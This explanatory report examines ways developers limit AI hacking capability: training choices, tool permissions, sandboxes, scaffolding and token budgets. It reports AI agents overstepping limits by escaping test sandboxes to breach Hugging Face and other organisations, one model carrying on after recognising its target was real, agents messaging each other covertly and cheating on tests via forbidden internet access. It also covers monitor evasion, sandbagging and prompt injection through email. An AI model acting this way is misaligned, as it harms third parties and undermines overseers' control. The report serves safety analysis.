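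The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as training for hacking. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on any security-related tasks. According to harshitrathod, the security researchers claim only that they did not *explicitly* train these capabilities. A large collection of programming tasks could easily include some security bugs, and outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's. Mythos Preview's pretraining data will also have included text about hacking, unless Anthropic filtered it out.

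A second, more explicit case is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. Its *System Card* (2026) states that Anthropic did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes any skill at them to general improvements. The card compares Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with all safeguards switched off.

In one test, OSS-Fuzz, a model must find a flaw in open-source software without being told where to look, then exploit it. In another, the model receives crashes in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine and must produce full exploits. ExploitBench is a similar test using flaws in Chrome's engine. CyScenarioBench simulates attacks that need many linked steps.

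| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least some progress | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was not deliberately trained in hacking, but this evidently did not keep its hacking skill low. It produced six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reprints findings from the AI Security Institute, which tested an early version of Opus 5. That version completed a simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts, and the institute judged it capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it has access to them.

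Opus 5 found flaws almost as well as Mythos 5, but was much worse at building exploits from them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes its weakness at cyber offence partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. This would make sense if finding flaws is close to everyday debugging, while building exploits needs techniques that programmers seldom practise.

But Mythos Preview counts against that explanation. Anthropic says it was not explicitly trained in hacking either, yet it produced complete exploits in 70.8% of its attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. A sufficiently capable model can apparently learn to build exploits without targeted practice. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could come from general differences between them.

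### How to measure the transfer

A better test would start with two copies of one model, give one copy extra practice in programming and the other an equal amount of practice in hacking, and compare their progress at hacking:

transfer = gain in hacking from programming practice ÷ gain in hacking from hacking practice

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the original model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, the copy that practised programming solves 44%, and the copy that practised hacking solves 50%. The gains are 24 and 30 points, so transfer is 24/30, or 80%. A developer who replaced the hacking tasks with programming tasks would lower the final hacking score by only 6 points. If transfer were 10%, the same decision would lower it by 27 points. The choice of environments therefore limits a skill strongly only if the skill has little in common with the rest of the training.

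Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 doesn't give the rate of transfer into hacking, because the models probably differ in much more than their practice tasks. Two earlier results are consistent with a high rate, though neither measured it. Training on Wallace and colleagues' 264 hacking challenges hardly improved gpt-oss, perhaps because general training had already given it most of what such practice offers, though a larger set might have had more effect. By Moonshot's own figures, its restricted model still solved about four in five hacking tasks without the text or the practice.

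The measurement also assumes that the model tries its best. A model that withheld effort on hacking tasks during training would seem to lack a skill it has. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5, however, found no sign of such sandbagging.

Transfer can also make the limit easier to undo in an open-weight model, because a model that already has most of the component skills from programming has less left to learn. The practice material is also easier to get than hazardous biology text, because security researchers publish automatically scored challenges for teaching and testing. However, reinforcement learning on a large model requires far more compute and engineering than fine-tuning on ten examples, so this limit may hold better against an individual than against a well-funded group.

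### The attempt to reduce hacking skill in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has tried to do more than leave out hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that while training Opus 4.7, which followed Opus 4.6 in April 2026, the company experimented with reducing certain cyber capabilities "differentially", meaning relative to the model's other abilities. Opus 4.7 was also the first model on which Anthropic tested safeguards it wanted ready before releasing any model as capable as Mythos Preview more widely.

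Ideally, programming would improve a lot and hacking little or not at all. The programming figures below are for SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, as reported by The Decoder. The hacking figures come from the card for Mythos Preview and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. In CyberGym, a model is given a description of a known flaw in real software and has to trigger it. All the models were tested without safeguards.

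| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro: tasks solved | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym: flaws reproduced | 67% | 73.1% | 83.1% |
| Firefox: complete exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 1.2% | 70.8% |

The Firefox entry for Opus 4.6 comes from earlier, less formal work with the same browser, so it is only roughly comparable. Taking the other numbers at face value, Opus 4.7 closed 45% of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in programming:

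(64.3 − 53.4) ÷ (77.8 − 53.4) ≈ 45%

The same calculation gives 38% for CyberGym. Opus 4.7's score for building exploits remained close to zero. Based on these figures, any reduction was slight for reproducing flaws and might have been larger for exploiting them.

The CyberGym comparison is unreliable, however, because Anthropic published the two scores in different cards and may have changed its test settings between them. Its card for Opus 4.7 reportedly describes that model and Opus 4.6 as close in cyber capabilities. If they were level, Opus 4.7 gained 11 points in programming and none in reproducing flaws, which would look much more like a successful reduction. How successful the experiment appears therefore depends on a six-point difference that may come from the test rather than the models.

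Other tests don't settle the matter. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, is too easy to be useful here. Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic ran, and so did Opus 4.6, according to hugobowne's transcription of the card's chart, in *Section 3*. In Cheng and colleagues' test with 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money), only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited one particular contract. That doesn't suggest a severe loss of skill, but a single contract is weak evidence either way.

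The low Firefox score needn't reflect a reduction either, because the ability to build exploits seems to appear suddenly as models improve. On ExploitBench, Cheng and colleagues describe a "capability cliff" where a model must escape the protected area that confines the browser's code. Mythos Preview was the only model they tested that could do this reliably. A somewhat weaker model might therefore score near zero on exploits whether or not its developer had reduced this ability in training.

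Opus 4.8, released in May, offers a limited comparison with Opus 4.7. The cyber section of its system card lists filters as Anthropic's protection against misuse and doesn't mention reducing cyber capabilities during training. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests. It reproduced 78.8% of the CyberGym flaws and produced complete Firefox exploits for 8.8% of targets, up from 1.2%. Its rate of at least partial success on Firefox rose from 35.2% to 68.8%. The two models were about equal on OSS-Fuzz, though Opus 4.7 got further on a few targets.

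If Anthropic dropped the reduction for Opus 4.8, the rise on the Firefox test might reflect capability that the reduction had suppressed. But Opus 4.8 was also better than Opus 4.7 in nearly every other field, so ordinary progress could explain the rise. Opus 4.8's score of 8.8% is still far below Mythos Preview's 70.8%, which is consistent with a sudden jump at a higher level of general capability.

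To isolate the effect of the reduction, Anthropic would have to train a second Opus 4.7 in the same way but without it, then give both models the same tests. These would need to include debugging and security repairs, because damaging those skills would make the model less useful to programmers. Without such a comparison, the case shows only that Anthropic tried to limit hacking skill during training and that the finished model could still reproduce nearly three-quarters of a large set of known flaws.

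The filters had a much clearer effect. With safeguards on, Opus 4.7's CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1% and Opus 4.8's from 78.8% to 1.0%. These safeguards withhold the capability, and Anthropic exempts security professionals who apply.

### Staying within the authorised scope

Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach a model which systems it may access. A security tester hired to examine one company's website should not break into another company's systems. Training a model to respect such boundaries changes its disposition, but its ability to break in can stay the same or improve.

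OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra is better at finding and exploiting flaws than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did far better than Sol. During that test, Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit.

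To test whether the models would stay within scope, OpenAI placed tempting targets in the simulated infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into those targets in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, although it still solved some of the assigned tasks. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's rejection of one of its actions.

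The exploit tests show that Astra could do more than Sol, even though it tended to do less of what OpenAI had forbidden. Someone who measured only how often the two models attacked systems outside their task would wrongly conclude that Astra had lost an ability.

The comparison comes from OpenAI's own simulations, which resemble an incident the company already knew about. A model that behaves well in them may behave differently with other tools, other targets or a longer task. Scope training also mainly addresses the model acting on its own. When a malicious user assigns an attack as the task, OpenAI relies on refusals, filters and restricted access to prevent it.

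Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. Early versions sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task, for example by editing files they had no permission to edit. The company adjusted the training several times and believes the final version is greatly improved. That version was still Anthropic's most capable model at hacking. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. A model's risk can therefore increase even as its behaviour improves, if its capabilities keep growing.

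### Pausing the training

A developer can also control when a model acquires a capability. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

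OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems and monitor them more closely. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automatic investigators. The company aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to stop the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored activity.

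OpenAI said the large run restarted on 28 August under the new requirements, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The pause did not reduce what the run could eventually teach the model. Two weeks is also a short delay in a fast-moving field. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. The delay was useful mainly because OpenAI could build protections before the model became more capable.

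Anthropic at first saw no need to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Pausing selected environments is less disruptive than stopping all reinforcement learning, because the model can continue to practise everything else. But it also limits hacking less, since the model may keep getting better at it through ordinary programming tasks.

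## Deciding which tools and permissions a system gets

A language model only produces text. When an AI agent sends an email or breaks into a server, other software has carried out instructions the model wrote. A developer who controls that software can limit what the system does without changing the model.

### How a model acts

Suppose a user asks an assistant to add up a column in a spreadsheet. The model receives the question along with a list of the tools it may call. It writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool (here, one that runs code) and gives the tool's arguments (here, the program to run). Software outside the model checks the request against a set of rules. If the rules allow it, the software runs the program and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its answer or another request. If the rules forbid the request, the software returns an error and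 runs nothing.

A permission check can withhold a capability without changing the model's weights. An engineer can remove a tool from a running system, restore it a minute later, or give it to only one group of customers.

Taking away a tool stops a model from taking some actions but doesn't remove its knowledge. A model that can't run code can still write a program, and the user can run it, paste the error message back and ask for a correction. This is slow and needs a person at every step, so it hinders a task with hundreds of steps far more than one with three. Removing tools is therefore a strong limit on unattended hacking but a weak one on dangerous questions about pathogens, where the harm comes from the answer itself.

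### The parts of a permission system

The simplest rule is a list of allowed tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product with a visual browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to the user's data, such as Google Drive files. A developer could offer any of these without the others.

Many tools are too broad to allow or forbid outright, so the rules also cover arguments and destinations. An assistant might be allowed to send email only to addresses inside the user's company, or to open files only in one folder. Such rules suit narrow tools but work less well for a tool that runs code, because it is hard to tell everything a program will do from its text.

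Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let software act on someone's behalf. If an agent has a key that only permits reading a database, the database will reject a request to delete data, even if the developer's check let it through. But a key works for anyone who holds it, and when many agents share one, it is hard to tell which agent did what.

Isolated execution limits the damage when a program does something unexpected. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. A program that deletes every file it can find will delete only the files in the sandbox. Network restrictions limit which other machines the sandbox can contact. A developer needs both, because code in a sandbox with unrestricted internet access can still attack other people's systems.

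The software can wait for a person's approval before it makes a payment or does something else that is hard to reverse. But people are slow, and someone who sees hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them carefully. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews any request that needs elevated permissions, then either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The agents in those records had no reviewer to get around, so the reviewer might catch less in live use.

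*Least privilege* is the usual principle for setting these permissions. Each program or agent gets only the permissions its current task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. The "principle of least capability" from the *Gradient Routing* work applies much the same idea to a model's weights. Least privilege is easier to follow with ordinary software than with agents. A payroll program needs the same few files every month, but nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need to plan a trip or repair an unfamiliar program. An agent with too few permissions keeps failing, so developers are strongly tempted to grant too many.

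### How two harmless permissions combine

Consider an assistant that may read its user's mailbox and browse the web. It can't send email, delete anything or spend money.

| Permissions | The worst a mistaken or manipulated assistant could do |
|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Give its own user a false account of the mail |
| Browse the web | Bring back false information |
| Both | Pass the contents of private mail to a stranger's website |

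An assistant that can both read a mailbox and browse the web can leak private information, because it has access to that information and a way to send it to strangers. Either tool alone lacks one of the two. Even "read-only" browsing creates this risk when combined with the mailbox, since loading a web page also sends information to the site.

This can go wrong even if the assistant has no bad intentions. Anyone can send the user an email containing instructions that the assistant may mistake for the user's own. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

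Private information can leak whenever a system has one permission that reads it and another that sends something out. With r permissions of the first kind and s of the second, there are r × s possible routes for a leak. An assistant that can read mail, a calendar and stored files, and can also browse the web and post to a chat service, has 3 × 2 = 6 such routes. Removing the browser leaves 3. Permissions can combine harmfully in other ways too, so a cautious developer would check every pair. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n permissions, which is 10 for 5 permissions and 190 for 20.

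To block the mailbox route, a developer could have the software switch off the browser once the assistant opens the mailbox, limit browsing to a short list of sites, or ask the user before each page loads. All of these have drawbacks. Switching off the browser would prevent the assistant from checking whether the flight in yesterday's email is on time, because it has to read the email before using the web. Allowing only the airline's site would be enough for this task, but a person or program would have to work out which sites to allow for every new task.

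Checking permissions one request at a time also misses harm that builds up over a long task. In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running internal model whose steps could each look acceptable even when they led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Such a model can also learn which actions an approval system fails to catch. OpenAI took the model out of internal use and rebuilt its safeguards to cover whole sequences of actions as well as single ones.

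### What tools add to a model's abilities

To measure what a tool adds, researchers can run one model twice on the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same run-time budget:

tool gain = score with the tool − score without it

How much a tool helps depends on what the model lacks. A search tool supplies facts, a terminal lets the model test its guesses, and a connector supplies private information that the model could not have learned in training. For example, the browser that Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss helped it in biology but rarely in hacking.

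Search also weakens limits set earlier in training. Filtered models can still use text they are given, so if a developer filters virology out of the training data and then connects the model to the open web, the model gets access to some of what the filter removed. The developer could also screen the search results, but the screen would have to work on text written after the training data was collected.

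Access to tools can also change what a test measures. Before July 2026, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Agents then gained internet access they were not supposed to have. OpenAI reports that most of the agents found the correct answers by cheating with material published online, and that 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198. Scores from those runs would have risen a great deal even if the models had become no better at exploiting the flaws they were given.

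An agent limited to an offline copy of the web can still look up a test's answers if the copy contains them. In September, an OpenAI agent had to identify the writer of a blog post. It guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information, and searched for the answer in a copy of the test's dataset among its stored web pages, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A fair comparison of a system with and without search therefore has to exclude the test's answers from the pages it can search.

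### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In 2026, agents at two companies got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. These incidents are the clearest evidence of how well permissions restrict what agents can do.

OpenAI ran ExploitGym in sandboxes that gave each agent a terminal, a code runner and, for some tasks, a browser. It controlled the network separately to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic, keep agents away from prohibited destinations and make their network activity traceable. In most settings, it also wanted agents to work in isolation from one another. When tasks required extra software, agents could fetch it from an internal service instead of the public internet. The agents shared a set of credentials for this service, which had its own internet connection.

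The environment failed to keep the agents apart or offline. Agents left each other notes on the service using only the shared credentials they legitimately had, and the notes gradually became a message board. Agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

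Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face; they were looking for solutions to their tasks.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, a team noticed that agents were exchanging messages and using forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the known routes and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet.

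After OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound traffic from the sandboxes and removed the software service from that environment. It has since required high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network isolation. Automated monitors must also watch the reasoning of any model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing.

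OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour with hindsight. The alarm in June also shows that monitoring helps only if someone acts on the alerts.

The company then tested how much the missing safeguards mattered. With the instructions and harness that customers get, models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. These safeguards make attacks less likely but don't change what the sandbox allows. If the original rate were 50% (an invented figure), a hundredfold reduction would still leave 50 attempts in every 10,000 runs.

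### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

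The models had to find a secret on a simulated network built by Irregular, a company that creates security tests. The set-up should have kept them inside the simulation, and their instructions stated that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did have access, so they didn't have to defeat any barrier to get out. The instructions also didn't specify where they could look for the secret.

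In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

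The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped its attack, but only after breaking in. Anthropic finds the newest model's behaviour somewhat encouraging but warns that these were not controlled comparisons. Two of the models had only one run each, so the results are very weak evidence of a trend.

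Anthropic halted its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It planned to extend continuous monitoring, improve its tools for investigating incidents and check its outside vendors more rigorously. It also thinks the incidents would have been less likely if it had checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs live. These are ordinary precautions, and their absence matters more than the models' skill, since the models used basic methods. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

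Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That seems right for the open connection, but less so for the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its environment.

Deliberately allowing internet access creates a similar problem if nobody sets rules for its use. In August, OpenAI described tests by the AI Security Institute in which agents had open internet access but no explicit instructions on how they were allowed to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the simulated network, and the institute named the missing instructions as a possible cause.

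### OpenAI's September training run

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the network controls that OpenAI had tightened after the Hugging Face incident.

In the blog post task, the agent could search a stored copy of the web. According to OpenAI's account, as quoted by Business Standard, the safety case relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. One control blocked the agent's direct attempt to contact a public chatbot, but another route out had a gap in its filtering. The agent used that route to send the chatbot a series of questions, most of which contained clues from the task.

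Monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically. OpenAI had expected it to, though staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The training already penalised this behaviour correctly, but the penalty was not enough to prevent it.

OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and shortened the list of outside addresses that the environment can look up. It also did not let its most capable models train or use tools until it had tested the fixes. The company called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones. No breach of an outside system was reported, but this was the first such incident since the company strengthened its security.

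### How far a developer can rely on permissions

Permissions can be more precise than limits in the weights. A developer can let an assistant read a calendar but not change it, which no known method of filtering or unlearning could do. Permissions are also easy to reverse if they turn out to be too strict. The same sandbox works for any model, including one whose abilities nobody has measured yet, which made tool limits useful for Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI required restricted network and tool access for the model before it had decided whether Astra was at the "Critical" level.

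But a permission system only works if every part is set correctly, and the parts often belong to different teams or companies. Adding barriers helps less when they share a weakness. If each of two barriers has a 1% chance of containing a gap, the chance that both do is 0.01% if the gaps are independent, but still 1% if the gaps come from a faulty service that both rely on. A second barrier on one route also doesn't protect other routes, as the September run showed.

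Tool limits are well suited to preventing hacking because an attack requires actions, but a model that is good at hacking is also better at getting past those limits. Skill at finding software flaws helps a model escape a sandbox, which knowledge of biological viruses does not.

Before it resumed training, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own defences, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The agents found previously unknown flaws and configuration errors that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed what they found. It says they found no route to the internet that was trivial to exploit while hiding the activity from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility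 of routes that take more effort.

Two outside reviewers, METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Still, a developer can run such tests repeatedly and repair the sandbox each time without retraining the model.

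These limits require the developer to run the software that carries out the model's requests, but many business customers connect a hosted model to their own tools. The developer's servers then send back only the text of a request, and the customer's computers act on it. The developer can refuse to produce the request or close the account, but it can't sandbox the customer's computers. With an open-weight model, the developer can't do any of these things.

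## Limiting the scaffolding and the run-time budget

With good scaffolding and enough run-time compute, a model can solve tasks that the same weights fail without them. A developer can limit both in its own products but has much less control over what other people build. Customers who connect a hosted model to their own tools usually write some of the scaffolding themselves.

### What scaffolding does

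A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. All the information the model needs for a task has to be in the window or in its weights. An agent that spends hours repairing a program soon accumulates more files, commands and error messages than the window holds. The simplest harness deletes the oldest text. A better one has the model replace that text with a summary, which is called compaction, or lets the model save notes and reread them later.

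Scaffolding can also split a task among copies of the model. One copy writes a plan, others carry out the steps, and the scaffolding passes results between them. It may also check the work, for instance by running a program's tests and returning the errors to the model, or start several attempts and choose among them.

All of this takes run-time compute. A model can use more of it by writing more reasoning before each answer, working through a longer run, or making more separate attempts.

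In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated what such additions were worth. They took gains that other researchers had published and calculated how much extra training would have had the same effect:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to reach the improved score without the addition ÷ training compute actually used

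Most of the surveyed additions had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and having a trained verifier pick the best had a gain above 26, but used about 200 times as much run-time compute. Any extra training these additions needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

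This ratio is roughly the reverse of compute slowdown. On the same test, an addition with a gain of 5 would cancel a limit with a slowdown of 5. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and don't have much confidence in any single estimate. The figures are also old. Developers now train models to reason step by step, so the gain from that technique is already in the weights. Only newer comparisons can show what scaffolding still adds.

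### Two harnesses, one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. The scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives results for the same model in two harnesses.

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and to compact long conversations. ARC Prize tested both at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

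| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate total cost, Standard | Approximate total cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

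Astra's best score rose from 62.7% in the Standard harness to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, and the better run also cost less. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, but more effort didn't always help, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the Provider Adapter, effort made little difference, and even with no reasoning Astra scored far higher than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

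OpenAI had found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, while Sol used a sixth as many output tokens. The original harness had discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

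OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the general finding. The difference between harnesses is easy to overlook. Astra's 99.9% circulated widely alongside Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the news site had made this comparison too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

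### What one outsider built

The developer controls retained reasoning, but scaffolding built by outsiders can also have a large effect. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for an earlier ARC Prize test, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. Land, an independent researcher, built the system over several months with the help of AI tools.

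His software produces up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from a text version of the grids, some from a picture, and some from programs that the models write. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates and the reasoning behind them, and rank the two best, since the test allows two guesses.

ARC Prize verified a score of 72.9% for Land's system, which combined three companies' models. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, had 54.2%. Part of the gain comes from the models' different strengths. The system cost $38.99 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 alone at its highest effort scored 52.9% for $1.90, so Land paid about 20 times as much for another 20 points. Land notes that newer models soon narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. Even if a developer tries to limit a capability, a determined outsider can sometimes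 get a later model's performance early by paying more for each task.

### Hacking success and the token budget

Puzzles are a narrow test, but run-time compute also affects how well models hack. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack on a network, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports work with the testing company Irregular, found that success on shorter hacking tasks grows roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. Around 8% of AISI's tasks yielded only when it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million.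 Going from 2 to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one would add

(30 − 5) ÷ 4.6 ≈ 5.4 percentage points

By the same arithmetic, a cap that halved the 50-million-token budget in this example would lower the success rate from 30% to about 25%, so a developer would have to cut the budget very deeply to stop the model from succeeding.

A token cap limits long tasks more than short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, and would need billions for a week's work. Models completed a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours only with a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

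AISI also estimated the length of the hacking tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that a leading model could complete with an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

A token cap therefore works roughly as a cap on the length of a task. Raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25%, so a cap tight enough to hinder hackers would also hinder programmers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), found that newer models need fewer output tokens for the hacking tasks they can solve, so a cap would also become less restrictive over time.

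### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A user can also spend the budget on many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a limit lowers a model's chance of solving a task from 20% to 2% (these numbers are invented). In a test with a single attempt, the limit looks very strong. With 100 attempts, however, the limited model has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To reach a 90% chance of success, a user needs 11 attempts with the unlimited model and 114 with the limited one. The limit therefore requires about ten times as many attempts, which may or may not be enough to deter someone.

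The formula fails if p is an average over different tasks. An average of 2% could mean that the model has a 20% chance on one task in ten and no chance on the others. The model would then never solve more than 10% of the tasks, however many attempts a user makes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) tested 128 mathematics problems and found that failures on any one problem became exponentially rarer with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly, following a power law, because the model's chance on some of them was tiny.

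Attempts by the same model are also seldom fully independent. On one of Land's puzzles, 12 candidates gave the same wrong answer, 8 more agreed on a different wrong answer, and one was right. Repeated answers within a single long run are even more alike. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and stopped a run when three answers in a row were equivalent. On FrontierMath's hard mathematics problems, 94% of the runs without feedback ended this way, and the other 6% used up their tokens.

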